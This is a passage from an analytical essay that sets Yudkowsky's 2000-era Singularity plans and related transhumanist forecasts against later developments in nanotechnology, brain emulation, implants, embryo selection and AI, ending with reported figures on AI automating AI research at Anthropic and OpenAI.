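The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres think these links are part of a much larger pattern. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is the hope that people will use technology to transform themselves and spread through the universe. Longtermism is the view that our effects on the distant future matter enormously.

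In the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, Gebru and Torres argued that the seven form one "bundle", sharing many leaders and an origin in twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, its adherents use the threat of human extinction to justify building unsafe systems, and draw attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms.

Many of the same people were indeed involved. Max More, commenting on an article in the newsletter Roots of Progress, wrote that most of current transhumanism grew from the Extropians, and that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had taken part. More has an interest in making the Extropians look important, and he also credits them with Bitcoin, but the archive of their mailing list confirms that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote for it. Goertzel held several roles at once. In *Transhumanisten Interview* (Goertzel, 2011), he described his work chairing Humanity Plus, building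 human-level AI and researching ageing. Until the previous year, he had also been the Singularity Institute's director of research.

They did not all believe the same things. In that interview Goertzel called guaranteed Friendly AI "a chimera". He wanted people to develop advanced AI soon, because he thought a sudden takeoff would become more likely as other technologies improved. Yudkowsky thought that building AI without solving friendliness first would be fatal. Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, accused Gebru and Torres of treating different philosophies as a single movement, and Eli Sennesh and James Hughes argued that some of the seven contradict each other. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that he had never met a cosmist. Goertzel was at least one, having published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, but his example is weak evidence that cosmism was a powerful ideology.

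The claim about eugenics fits some of the seven better than others. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist, so transhumanism does have an ancestor in eugenics. But *The Extropian Principles* left enhancement to individual choice, whereas governments had imposed eugenics by force. *The Plan to Singularity* did not rely on breeding or genetic engineering, and Yudkowsky preferred AI partly because improving people would take too long. Effective altruism drew heavily on the philosopher Peter Singer's arguments about global poverty, which were unrelated to the Extropians.

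The founding documents support the charge about extinction much more strongly. In 2000 Yudkowsky used the danger of nanowar to justify hurrying to build a superintelligence, and his plan gave the public no say. He also wanted to save people already alive, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because they had not agreed to the risk.

Gebru and Torres say that both the enthusiasts and the pessimists use their visions of the future to justify unlimited research and deregulation. This charge also fails against MIRI since its change of aims, because MIRI now wants an international agreement that would forbid the most advanced research. The philosopher Seth Lazar objected more broadly that the TESCREAL account is highly polemical and leaves out much of the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". The acronym helps trace who knew and funded whom, but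 it is a bad guide to what a particular person thinks should be done about AI.

### The comparison with religion

Gebru and Torres also compare the bundle to a secular religion with its own paradise and apocalypse. Horgan had made a similar comparison. He introduced Yudkowsky alongside a geneticist who believes in the resurrection of Jesus, as clever people whose beliefs he found preposterous. He called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from war, inequality and climate change, and asked Yudkowsky why that view was wrong.

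Yudkowsky answered, "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people." Some people would be escapist whether or not a machine could improve itself explosively, so meeting escapists among the believers is only weak evidence about whether one could. Suppose that 40% of believers would be escapists if an intelligence explosion were possible, and 50% if it were not. Someone who first thought the two equally likely and then met one escapist believer should lower the probability that an explosion is possible only from 50% to about 44%.

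This defends the forecast well, but the forecasters less well. Much of the early case rested on Yudkowsky's judgment, because his readers had no working program to examine. They had to decide how far to trust him, so his motives were relevant.

The early texts resemble religious ones in places. They describe a single event that ends death and ordinary history, a small group who understand what is coming, and a being wiser than any person. But, unusually for a faith, the movement gave dates that could turn out to be wrong, and its founder publicly renounced his central doctrine that superintelligence would be good. It also invited critics such as Horgan to its largest gathering, the Summit, where he debated Kurzweil in 2008. A critic could still reply that the change of doctrine only replaced salvation with the end of the world.

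Some people who build AI share the worry. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei complained that many public figures in AI talk like prophets leading their people to salvation and warned that it is "dangerous to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms."

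## What became of nanotechnology, uploading and human enhancement

In 2000, Yudkowsky gave dates for molecular nanotechnology, re-engineered adult brains and headbands linking brain and computer, and by October 2026 all those dates had passed. Nobody had built an assembler. Shops sold headbands that pick up electrical signals from the scalp, but neither headbands nor surgery had made a healthy adult noticeably more intelligent. Uploading was not due until 2040, and the most complex brain anyone had fully mapped was a fruit fly's.

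### The Drexler and Smalley debate

The best-known critic of Drexler's assemblers was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. He argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that a machine placing single atoms would also have to control the atoms around them. This would take several manipulators, which would be too big to fit because they are made of atoms themselves. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom might bond to the manipulator and fail to come off.

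Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter in 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced that letter and the three that followed. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers, and that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, would not need them. An assembler would position a whole molecule, and existing bonds would hold its atoms together.

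Smalley agreed that an assembler equipped with enzymes could do precise chemistry, but he argued that it could never make steel or a crystal of silicon, because enzymes work only in water. If Drexler wanted to do without water, Smalley said, he would have to explain a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Molecules in a liquid collide at random, which allows many unwanted reactions. In his "machine-phase" chemistry, conveyors and positioning devices would bring together only the molecules meant to react, and could do so about a million times a second. If a reaction gave the wrong product, designers could change the position or the molecules, or choose something else to build.

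In his final letter, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He expected only a "very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably. He also accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-copying robots.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since his designs did not use them. Experiments would have to settle how long Smalley's list was, and in 2003 neither man could cite enough of them to do so.

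### Where the nanotechnology money went

The United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, with Smalley among its leading supporters, and has since spent more than $40 billion on it. Most of the money went to materials, electronics, medicine and instruments. Researchers in all these fields called their work nanotechnology because it involved very small structures, so Drexler renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing".

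The New Atlantis (2004) argued that lawmakers believed they were investing in Drexler's vision, while the industry had more modest aims, such as stain-resistant trousers. Congress then asked for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), found that nobody could reliably predict how well more complex systems would work and that researchers should do experiments to find out, as quoted in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

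Few funders supported atomically precise manufacturing, though the Department of Energy eventually paid for five coordinated projects. Owen (2019) described one of them to the department in *Atomically Precise Manufacturing for 2D Designed Materials*. It aimed to place single atoms in silicon to within 0.4 nanometres, which is useful for quantum computers but far from building a machine that can build another machine.

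### Zyvex changes course

Drexler blamed the slow progress on a false belief that assemblers were impossible. Zyvex is a good test of this explanation, because its founder had money and believed assemblers were possible. Yudkowsky had wanted the company to know about the Singularitarians before it succeeded.

Jim Von Ehr started Zyvex in Texas in 1997 after selling a software company. Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote Zyvex's first design in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, in which a computer would break an object down into molecular building blocks and direct a huge number of tiny manipulators to assemble them. Von Ehr at first planned to spend $2 million to $3 million a year for ten years. According to the Foresight Institute's *Zyvex profiled by Forbes*, this grew into a plan to raise and spend $300 million over eight years.

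By 2004 Zyvex had decided that picking up and placing molecules would not be practical until it had tools whose atoms were in known positions. It turned to assembling microscopic parts and to growing silicon in atomically precise patterns. Freitas and Merkle report that in March 2004 Von Ehr announced a new ten-year plan for an assembler and admitted that it replaced a more ambitious one.

*The Nano Revolution*, a 2006 profile in D Magazine, reports that the company had raised more than $40 million by then, much of it from Von Ehr himself. It was selling microscope tools and carbon nanotubes, which made bicycle handlebars stronger and 15 to 20 percent lighter. Von Ehr was frustrated that when he told his scientists to use a machine to assemble a similar machine, they asked him how big the parts should be and how much force they needed. He thought that people with doctorates should work that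 out themselves.

Zyvex split into three companies in 2007, and Von Ehr kept one, Zyvex Labs. In 2022 it announced a machine that removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface so that researchers can put other atoms in the gaps. Its president told Dallas Innovates that the machine was for research, not manufacturing. Zyvex would probably have gone faster with the full $300 million, but its scientists lacked both a detailed design and the tools to make the first parts, so outsiders' disbelief cannot fully explain the slow progress.

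### Building with single atoms

The best results so far come from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, which has support from the Canadian government and a banknote printer. Its papers have many co-authors, including Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who used to work at Zyvex.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal needle over a surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. Researchers have used such needles to move atoms since 1989, but they rarely know how the atoms at the needle's tip are arranged. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) swapped the roles of probe and surface. They scattered tall, three-legged molecules over a silicon surface and used a broad, flat silicon probe. Each molecule acts as a needle that images the probe, and its tip can also react with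 the probe. The team removed a chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 attempts.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the method to add carbon:

1. They remove two hydrogen atoms from the probe, which leaves two reactive sites.
2. They choose a molecule and use a voltage to knock off its protective iodine atom. This exposes a pair of carbon atoms.
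3. They switch off the voltage, line up the molecule with the two sites, and move the surfaces together in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair, until a bond forms.
4. They pull the surfaces apart. The carbon pair breaks away from the molecule and stays on the probe.
5. They check the result with a fresh molecule.

The team placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. They then added a second pair on top of the first to make a chain of four carbon atoms, the longest so far. Building two such chains side by side takes four additions, which succeeded in 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of attempts, so the chance that all four succeed is about 70%. Even at 97% per step, a structure that needed 100 steps would come out perfect about one time in twenty, unless the builder could correct mistakes.

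The same molecule behaved much less predictably on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Blue, Morin and colleagues (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026) replaced the germanium atom at its centre with carbon and shortened its legs. The new molecule removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin (−196 °C). As a simple form of error correction, the team also removed a stray silicon atom that an earlier step had left on the surface.

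Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, from a cryonics newsletter, treats these results as substantial support for Drexler. Cryonicists have an interest in this conclusion because they hope such machines will repair them, but the article is right on the main point that mechanical positioning can produce a chosen reaction in a vacuum, without water or enzymes. The carbon also detaches, so designers can sometimes solve the problem of sticky fingers. Smalley's warning that chemistry is subtle also holds up. The team calculated that the carbon's bond to the molecule was slightly stronger than its bond to the probe, which gave no reason to expect the carbon to stay on the probe. Very few such reactions have been demonstrated so far.

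No molecular assembler exists. The Ottawa experiments use each molecule once, need extreme cold and an ultra-high vacuum, and have produced patterns of at most a few dozen atoms. All three papers come from one company, and other laboratories have not yet repeated the work. An assembler would have to reload its tools, handle many more reactions and make moving parts.

### Uploading: what an emulation needs

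In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, the first detailed plan for uploading. They divided the job into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model. Their milestones included automated scanning, a simulated cell that behaves like a real one, a simulated body, and complete emulations of small animals before a human one.

They thought the scan would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The computing power depended on how much detail the model needed, which nobody knew:

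| What the model includes | Operations per second | When a $1 million computer would manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| The main chemical processes in each neuron | 10²⁵ | 2044 |

Hardware is somewhat late. Frontier, the first supercomputer officially to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million. Scanning is much further behind. To make a connectome, a complete wiring map of a brain, researchers must cut the tissue into thousands of thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace every branch of every neuron from one slice to the next.

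| Tissue | Year published | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole roundworm | 1986 | 302 | About 7,000 |
| Brain of a fruit fly larva | 2023 | 3,016 | 548,000 |
| Brain of an adult fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 | About 50 million |
| One cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | 2025 | About 84,000 | About 520 million |
| Whole human brain, for comparison | None | About 86 billion | 100 trillion or more |

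In 2025 another team mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which have more than 166,000 neurons. The images of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, published in 2024, take up 1.4 petabytes. A whole human brain is about 1.4 million times the size of that sample, so images of it at the same resolution would take up about two million petabytes.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the adult fly's map into a working model in 2024. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the chemical that the first neuron probably releases determines whether it excites or inhibits the second. When the researchers switched on the neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones the fly needs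 to start feeding.

This was a success for such a simple model, but feeding is close to a reflex. The model has no hormones and does not learn, and its neurons do not fire until someone stimulates them. In 2025 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Nobody has mapped the whole mouse cortex, so the simulation's builders filled in most of the connections from general data about cell types and the links between regions. The simulation therefore imitates a typical mouse, while an upload has to reproduce a particular individual.

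A map of one brain would still leave out a lot. Electron microscope images show where a synapse is and roughly how large it is, but not directly how strongly it acts, how it changes with experience, or which ion channels the neuron has. They also miss chemicals that spread through the tissue and affect neurons with no direct connection. Researchers have had the roundworm's wiring since 1986 and still have no emulation that reproduces its full behaviour. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because some signals travelled outside the synapses.

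Hanson had compared uploading to translating a program line by line without knowing what it is for, which still requires knowing the language it is written in. Researchers have mapped most of the worm's wiring but do not yet understand well enough how its neurons behave. Yudkowsky's date of 2040 could still prove right, but the field would have to get from the fly brain to the human brain, which has about 600,000 times as many neurons, in fourteen years.

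### Implants restore lost abilities

Brain implants have made much more progress, though not in the direction the planners wanted. In 2004 surgeons gave Matthew Nagle, who had been paralysed in a knife attack, an implant with 96 electrodes that let him move a cursor by thinking. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, received the first implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink in January 2024. It has 1,024 electrodes, and he uses it to browse the internet and play chess. Neuralink reported 21 participants by January 2026.

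Other implants restore speech. A team at the University of California, Davis, reported in 2024 that a man with motor neurone disease could talk through a computer at about 32 words a minute by trying to speak. The system correctly identified 97.5% of his words, using a vocabulary of 125,000.

This is an enormous improvement for a person who cannot move or speak, but it would make a healthy person worse off. People normally talk at about 150 words a minute, and Neuralink measured Arbaugh's cursor control at 8 bits per second, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. An implant of this kind also only carries out decisions the brain has already made, so faster output would not help anyone understand a difficult proof.

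The closest thing to an implant that raises ability is an experimental memory aid. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus of epilepsy patients while the patients remembered something correctly, then stimulated the hippocampus with similar patterns. The patients' scores on memory tests rose by about 35%. But the study included only a few patients, and epilepsy often damages memory, so this may be another case of repair. Drugs do little to improve mental performance in healthy people. A 2020 review by Carl Roberts and colleagues found that modafinil improved it by about an eighth of a standard deviation on average.

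### Embryo selection

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can try to have a more intelligent child through embryo selection, in which several embryos are tested and the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence is implanted. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated the gain. They assumed that the relevant genetic differences between siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect genetic test would add about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5).

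Real tests are far from perfect, and one whose scores had a correlation of 0.3 with those genetic differences would add only about 3.5 points. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing from ten embryos with the tests then available would gain about 2.5 points. In the 28 large families with grown children that they studied, the child with the best genetic score for height was usually not the tallest. Tests have improved since then. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was offering couples a gain of more than six points.

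These are all estimates, because no published study has measured the intelligence of children selected this way. The oldest will still be too young to contribute to research by 2030, when Yudkowsky expected enhanced children to start doing so. A gain of a few points would matter if millions of parents used the method for generations, but it would not produce the superhuman minds that Vinge hoped for.

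### The deadline that passed

The nanotechnological weapons behind Yudkowsky's 2010 deadline were never built. He had put the chance that nanotechnology would still not exist after 2020 at 5% or less. His forecast assumed that nobody would intervene, and nobody banned assemblers, so the absence of these weapons can't be credited to a warning.

In his defence, Yudkowsky wrote in the plan that progress might be slower, and that people couldn't count on having until 2020. Preparing for a disaster that may come early is sensible. But this justifies precautions that take little effort, such as a paper on space stations, much better than it justifies hurrying to build a superintelligence, which might itself kill everyone.

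The dangers predicted from nanotechnology had not appeared by 2010, but they still could. Nothing in the record shows that assemblers are impossible, and the Ottawa experiments make them slightly more plausible. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little agreement on whether or when anyone would develop the technology. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* still counts the risks as possibly significant, but less urgent because so little money goes into developing it.

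A threat with no date gives far less reason to hurry than one due in ten years. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that ten more years of research would make AI safer, and that nanowar and an AI disaster are equally bad. If the chance of nanowar is 5% a year, waiting ten years carries a 40% risk of nanowar, so waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 40 percentage points. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the risk from waiting is 1%, and a much smaller improvement in safety is enough.

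People would probably also get some warning of a nanowar, because somebody would first have to make tools that reload, run many of them at once, and build a machine that can build another. A secret military programme might hide some of these steps. A capable AI might also speed them up, as the planners expected, in which case hurrying to build AI could bring the weapons sooner.

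## How AI developed, set against the plans

AI has advanced much further than nanotechnology or uploading, as Yudkowsky wanted, but by a very different route from the one in *The Plan to Singularity*. He expected programmers to design a mind by hand, starting with its ability to understand source code. Instead, companies trained large neural networks on human writing, and the networks could hold a conversation years before they could program reliably. More than a billion people were using AI before any system could improve itself without help.

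### What can fairly be scored

Most of the early plans depended on money and work that never came, so it would be unfair to count them simply as failed predictions. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, divide statements about future AI into four types, which need different tests:

- *Timelines* give a date for an event, such as Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030. They are right or wrong once the date has passed.
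- *Scenarios* describe what will follow if a condition is met. One example is Hanson's 1994 claim that a human-level AI that was cheap to run and easy to copy would put ordinary people out of work.
- *Plans* claim that a particular course of action will achieve a goal. A plan fails the test only if somebody carries it out and it doesn't work.
- *Issues and metastatements* are claims about a problem or about the whole field. Yudkowsky made one when he wrote that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would not be enough to build a mind.

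*The Plan to Singularity* contains all four. Its target date was 2010, but the plan needed up to $1 billion and never got it, so the missed target does not show that the plan would have failed with the money. Yudkowsky's claims about how AI works did not depend on his budget, so later events can be evidence for or against them.

He gave 2020 as the date for AI, although he assumed that progress would continue at the rate it had in 2000. The missed date looks worse because companies put far more money into AI than he had assumed, which should have made it arrive early.

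Armstrong and colleagues also warn against judging forecasts with hindsight. Their example is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, where ten researchers hoped to make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as language, abstraction and self-improvement. The forecast was badly wrong, but it was among the most credible anyone could have made at the time, because the organisers had worked with computers since the early days and had divided the problem into sensible parts.

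A fair judge would have considered the plan of 2000 weaker, because its author had not built an AI and had 45 years of other people's disappointments to learn from. But credentials are a poor guide here, since the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus knew little about AI and still correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism of the time would fade.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the Dartmouth organisers used everyday words for mental abilities, which made the abilities seem simpler than they were. Yudkowsky's plan for Aicore had the same problem. Its modules had to "notice", "understand" and "invent", and nobody knew how to program the last two.

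### The dates

Two researchers at MIRI collected 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave dates. Armstrong and colleagues analysed these and found that over a third put AI 15 to 25 years in the future, whatever the year of the prediction. Yudkowsky's date of 2020, given in 2000, and Kurzweil's of 2029, given in 2005, both fit this pattern. Experts disagreed with each other as much as non-experts did. Such dates are probably based on habit as much as on evidence.

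By November 2026, the predicted dates had passed for Good's ultraintelligent machine (the twentieth century), Goertzel's human-level AI (2012) and the Singularity Institute's seed AI (2005 to 2020). Vinge's range had four years left, and Kurzweil's date was three years away.

In 2020, the year Yudkowsky had given for AI, the most impressive new system was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. It wrote fluent paragraphs but often got facts wrong, and it was nowhere near able to redesign itself. By 2026, AI was doing much of the work of AI research under human supervision, but no system had designed its own successor unaided, so Yudkowsky's date was at least six years too early. He had expected nanotechnology first, in 2010, but it had still not arrived sixteen years later, so AI came before it.

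### The hardware forecasts

The forecasts of computing power did much better than the forecasts of AI.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: best supercomputer reaches 10¹⁴ operations per second | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom: best supercomputer reaches 10¹⁷ | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Moravec: 10¹⁴ for about $1,000 | 2020s | About half of this by 2025 |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | About 2020 | Missed by a factor of several hundred |

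The two supercomputers were IBM's Blue Gene/L and Summit. The $1,000 machine is Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, which went on sale in 2025 for $999 and performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ ordinary operations per second. It performs more at the lower precision that neural networks use, so Moravec was about right. These comparisons are rough because the forecasters did not all count the same kind of operation.

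Fast enough hardware did not produce AI, as Bostrom had already noted in 2005. The forecasters had mainly asked how fast a computer must be to run a mind, but training a neural network took more computation than running one.

GPT-3 illustrates the difference between the computation needed to run a model and to train it. Running it takes about two operations per word, or part of a word, for each of its 175 billion adjustable numbers. At ten words a second, this is 3.5 × 10¹² operations per second, less than a twentieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken a computer running at Moravec's figure about a hundred years. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have taken the same computer more than 6,000 years.

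In 2001 Yudkowsky thought he could build a seed AI on a cluster of ordinary computers, using a design meant to need much less learning than neural networks do. The computing power needed to train neural networks therefore does not refute him, but nobody has built a general AI with such a design.

The extra power came from chips made for video games, where the same calculation has to be done for every point on the screen. Yudkowsky had thought that chip makers would not put a thousand simple processors on a chip until an AI could adapt software to use them. Training a neural network also consists mostly of one simple calculation repeated many times, so it happened to suit these chips and no clever compiler was necessary. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used two graphics cards to train AlexNet, a network that easily won a contest in recognising photographs.

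### Stage by stage

| | Plan of 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Source of ability | Programmers write a module for each subject | Neural networks learn from human text |
| First strength | Understanding source code | Language, with reliable programming some years later |
| Money | $1 billion at most, from donors | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year, from companies |
| Ownership | Open-source code | The leading companies keep their best models private |
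| Self-redesign | An AI rewrites its own code before most people use AI | Over a billion users first; people still direct the research |
| Final run | A few days on a rented supercomputer, in secret | Repeated training runs in huge data centres, with some models kept for internal use |

The fifth row includes the plan's clearest mistake about the order of technologies. Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no way" people would program computers in ordinary language before the self-optimizing compiler existed, because the programs would run too slowly. By 2023 people were doing this without such a compiler. He also thought even an advanced Aicore might be good at coding tricks but unable to hold a philosophical conversation. GPT-3 could hold a passable philosophical conversation but programmed poorly.

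As for the users, Meta said in May 2025 that its AI assistant alone had a billion of them every month.

### Why learning from data changed the order

A language model gets most of its abilities from one exercise, which is predicting the next word. The order of events follows fairly directly from this:

1. Engineers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and show it text with the next word hidden. The network gives every possible word a probability. If the text is "water freezes at zero" and the next word is "degrees", a training program changes the numbers slightly so that "degrees" will be more probable next time. It does this for billions or trillions of words.
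2. A network that predicts well has to pick up grammar, facts and some reasoning, and nobody writes a module for any of them. Language came first because the internet contained an enormous amount of it.
3. The text also includes a great deal of computer code, often with comments in English, so the same network learns to program. But a paragraph with one wrong word is usually still useful, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. Good conversation therefore came before reliable programming.
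4. Computers can test code automatically. Engineers let the network write many programs, test them, and adjust the numbers to favour the ones that pass. This works only once the network sometimes succeeds, and then it can improve quickly.
5. Training is expensive, but anyone who can type can use the result. Companies had every reason to sell it to the public at once and spend the money on the next model, long before AI could contribute much to its own design.

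Modern AI takes a great deal of engineering, but its core is a simple principle applied with more hardware than Yudkowsky imagined. This counts heavily against his claim that simple principles and a lot of hardware would not be enough. Good came closer in 1965, when he expected a very large neural network trained by reward and punishment. Goertzel's team, however, had concluded from Webmind that a program could not learn language from text alone. They were right about Webmind, which had a tiny fraction of the text and computing power used to train modern models.

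Learning from data also changed what self-improvement means. The planned AI was supposed to read and rewrite its own source code. A neural network's abilities are stored in billions of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read like a program, so a model can't simply find a mistake in itself and correct it. It can help build a successor by writing training software, running experiments and interpreting the results. Each round needs a lot of computing power and may take months, while Yudkowsky imagined an AI rewriting itself in hours.

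### What the plans got right

AI developed well ahead of nanotechnology and uploading, as Yudkowsky had hoped, and this was the order that mattered most to him. He had reasoned that AI would be easy to invest in and speed up, and he was right. However, he had thought AI would need a deliberate campaign to come first, and the Singularitarians' own AI project contributed almost nothing. AI also came first partly because nanotechnology hardly started.

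He was right that programming would be one of the first profitable uses of AI. GitHub began charging for Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that programmers submitted about a billion changes to GitHub in all of 2025 and were submitting 275 million a week by mid-2026.

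Language models fit Yudkowsky's description of "scalable software" well, because they improve with more hardware and demand for them has funded new chip factories and data centres. Most of the money came from companies buying chips by the hundred thousand, not from ordinary customers who use word processors.

Yudkowsky predicted that people would program by telling a computer what they wanted. He wrote that if the hardware was too slow for every program to be a thinking AI, people would have AIs that write programs. This describes the coding tools of 2026 well, although he placed it late in his timeline and did not think the world needed it.

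### How much AI research AI does

The best evidence on self-improvement comes from AI companies, which have the data but also a commercial interest in what it shows. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said this increase almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality.

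Some of Anthropic's tests are closer to research. In one, the company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program is, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative, and shows very rapid progress at a task where the goal and the score are fixed in advance.

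In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

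A model's ability to choose the next research step is harder to test. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, acting as judge and able to see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The combined figure is about 42%, which is impressive but far from enough to replace the researcher.

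In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains its scale, which comes from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI needs no people. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

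The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic calculated this:

1. It took about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records for July.
2. It organised them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI they used.
4. A separate Claude model assigned the levels.

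So Claude graded its own work, or at least that of a closely related model. The index also turns a gradual change into steps. If many tasks were just below the line between AL3 and AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it by August. And the index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done.

OpenAI made a similar claim in September, also based on its own measurements. It said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that OpenAI hopes to have an AI that can make progress in deep learning research by March 2028.

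People are still a bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. The agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question, make a decision or approve something. Setting up and supervising AI took 22% of sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

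### Does the research go faster?

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a controlled trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. In a later trial, returning programmers were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both results were uncertain enough that there may have been no gain. METR thought the real gain could be much higher, because the trial was missing programmers and tasks that would have benefited most.

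In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers said that AI made them three times as fast but typically made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap is plausible, since people may use AI to speed through tasks that were hardly worth doing. That month, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, because the sample was small and the questions were too crude to reveal much about the level of risk.

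Anthropic's public risk report for August described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and adding that the real figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

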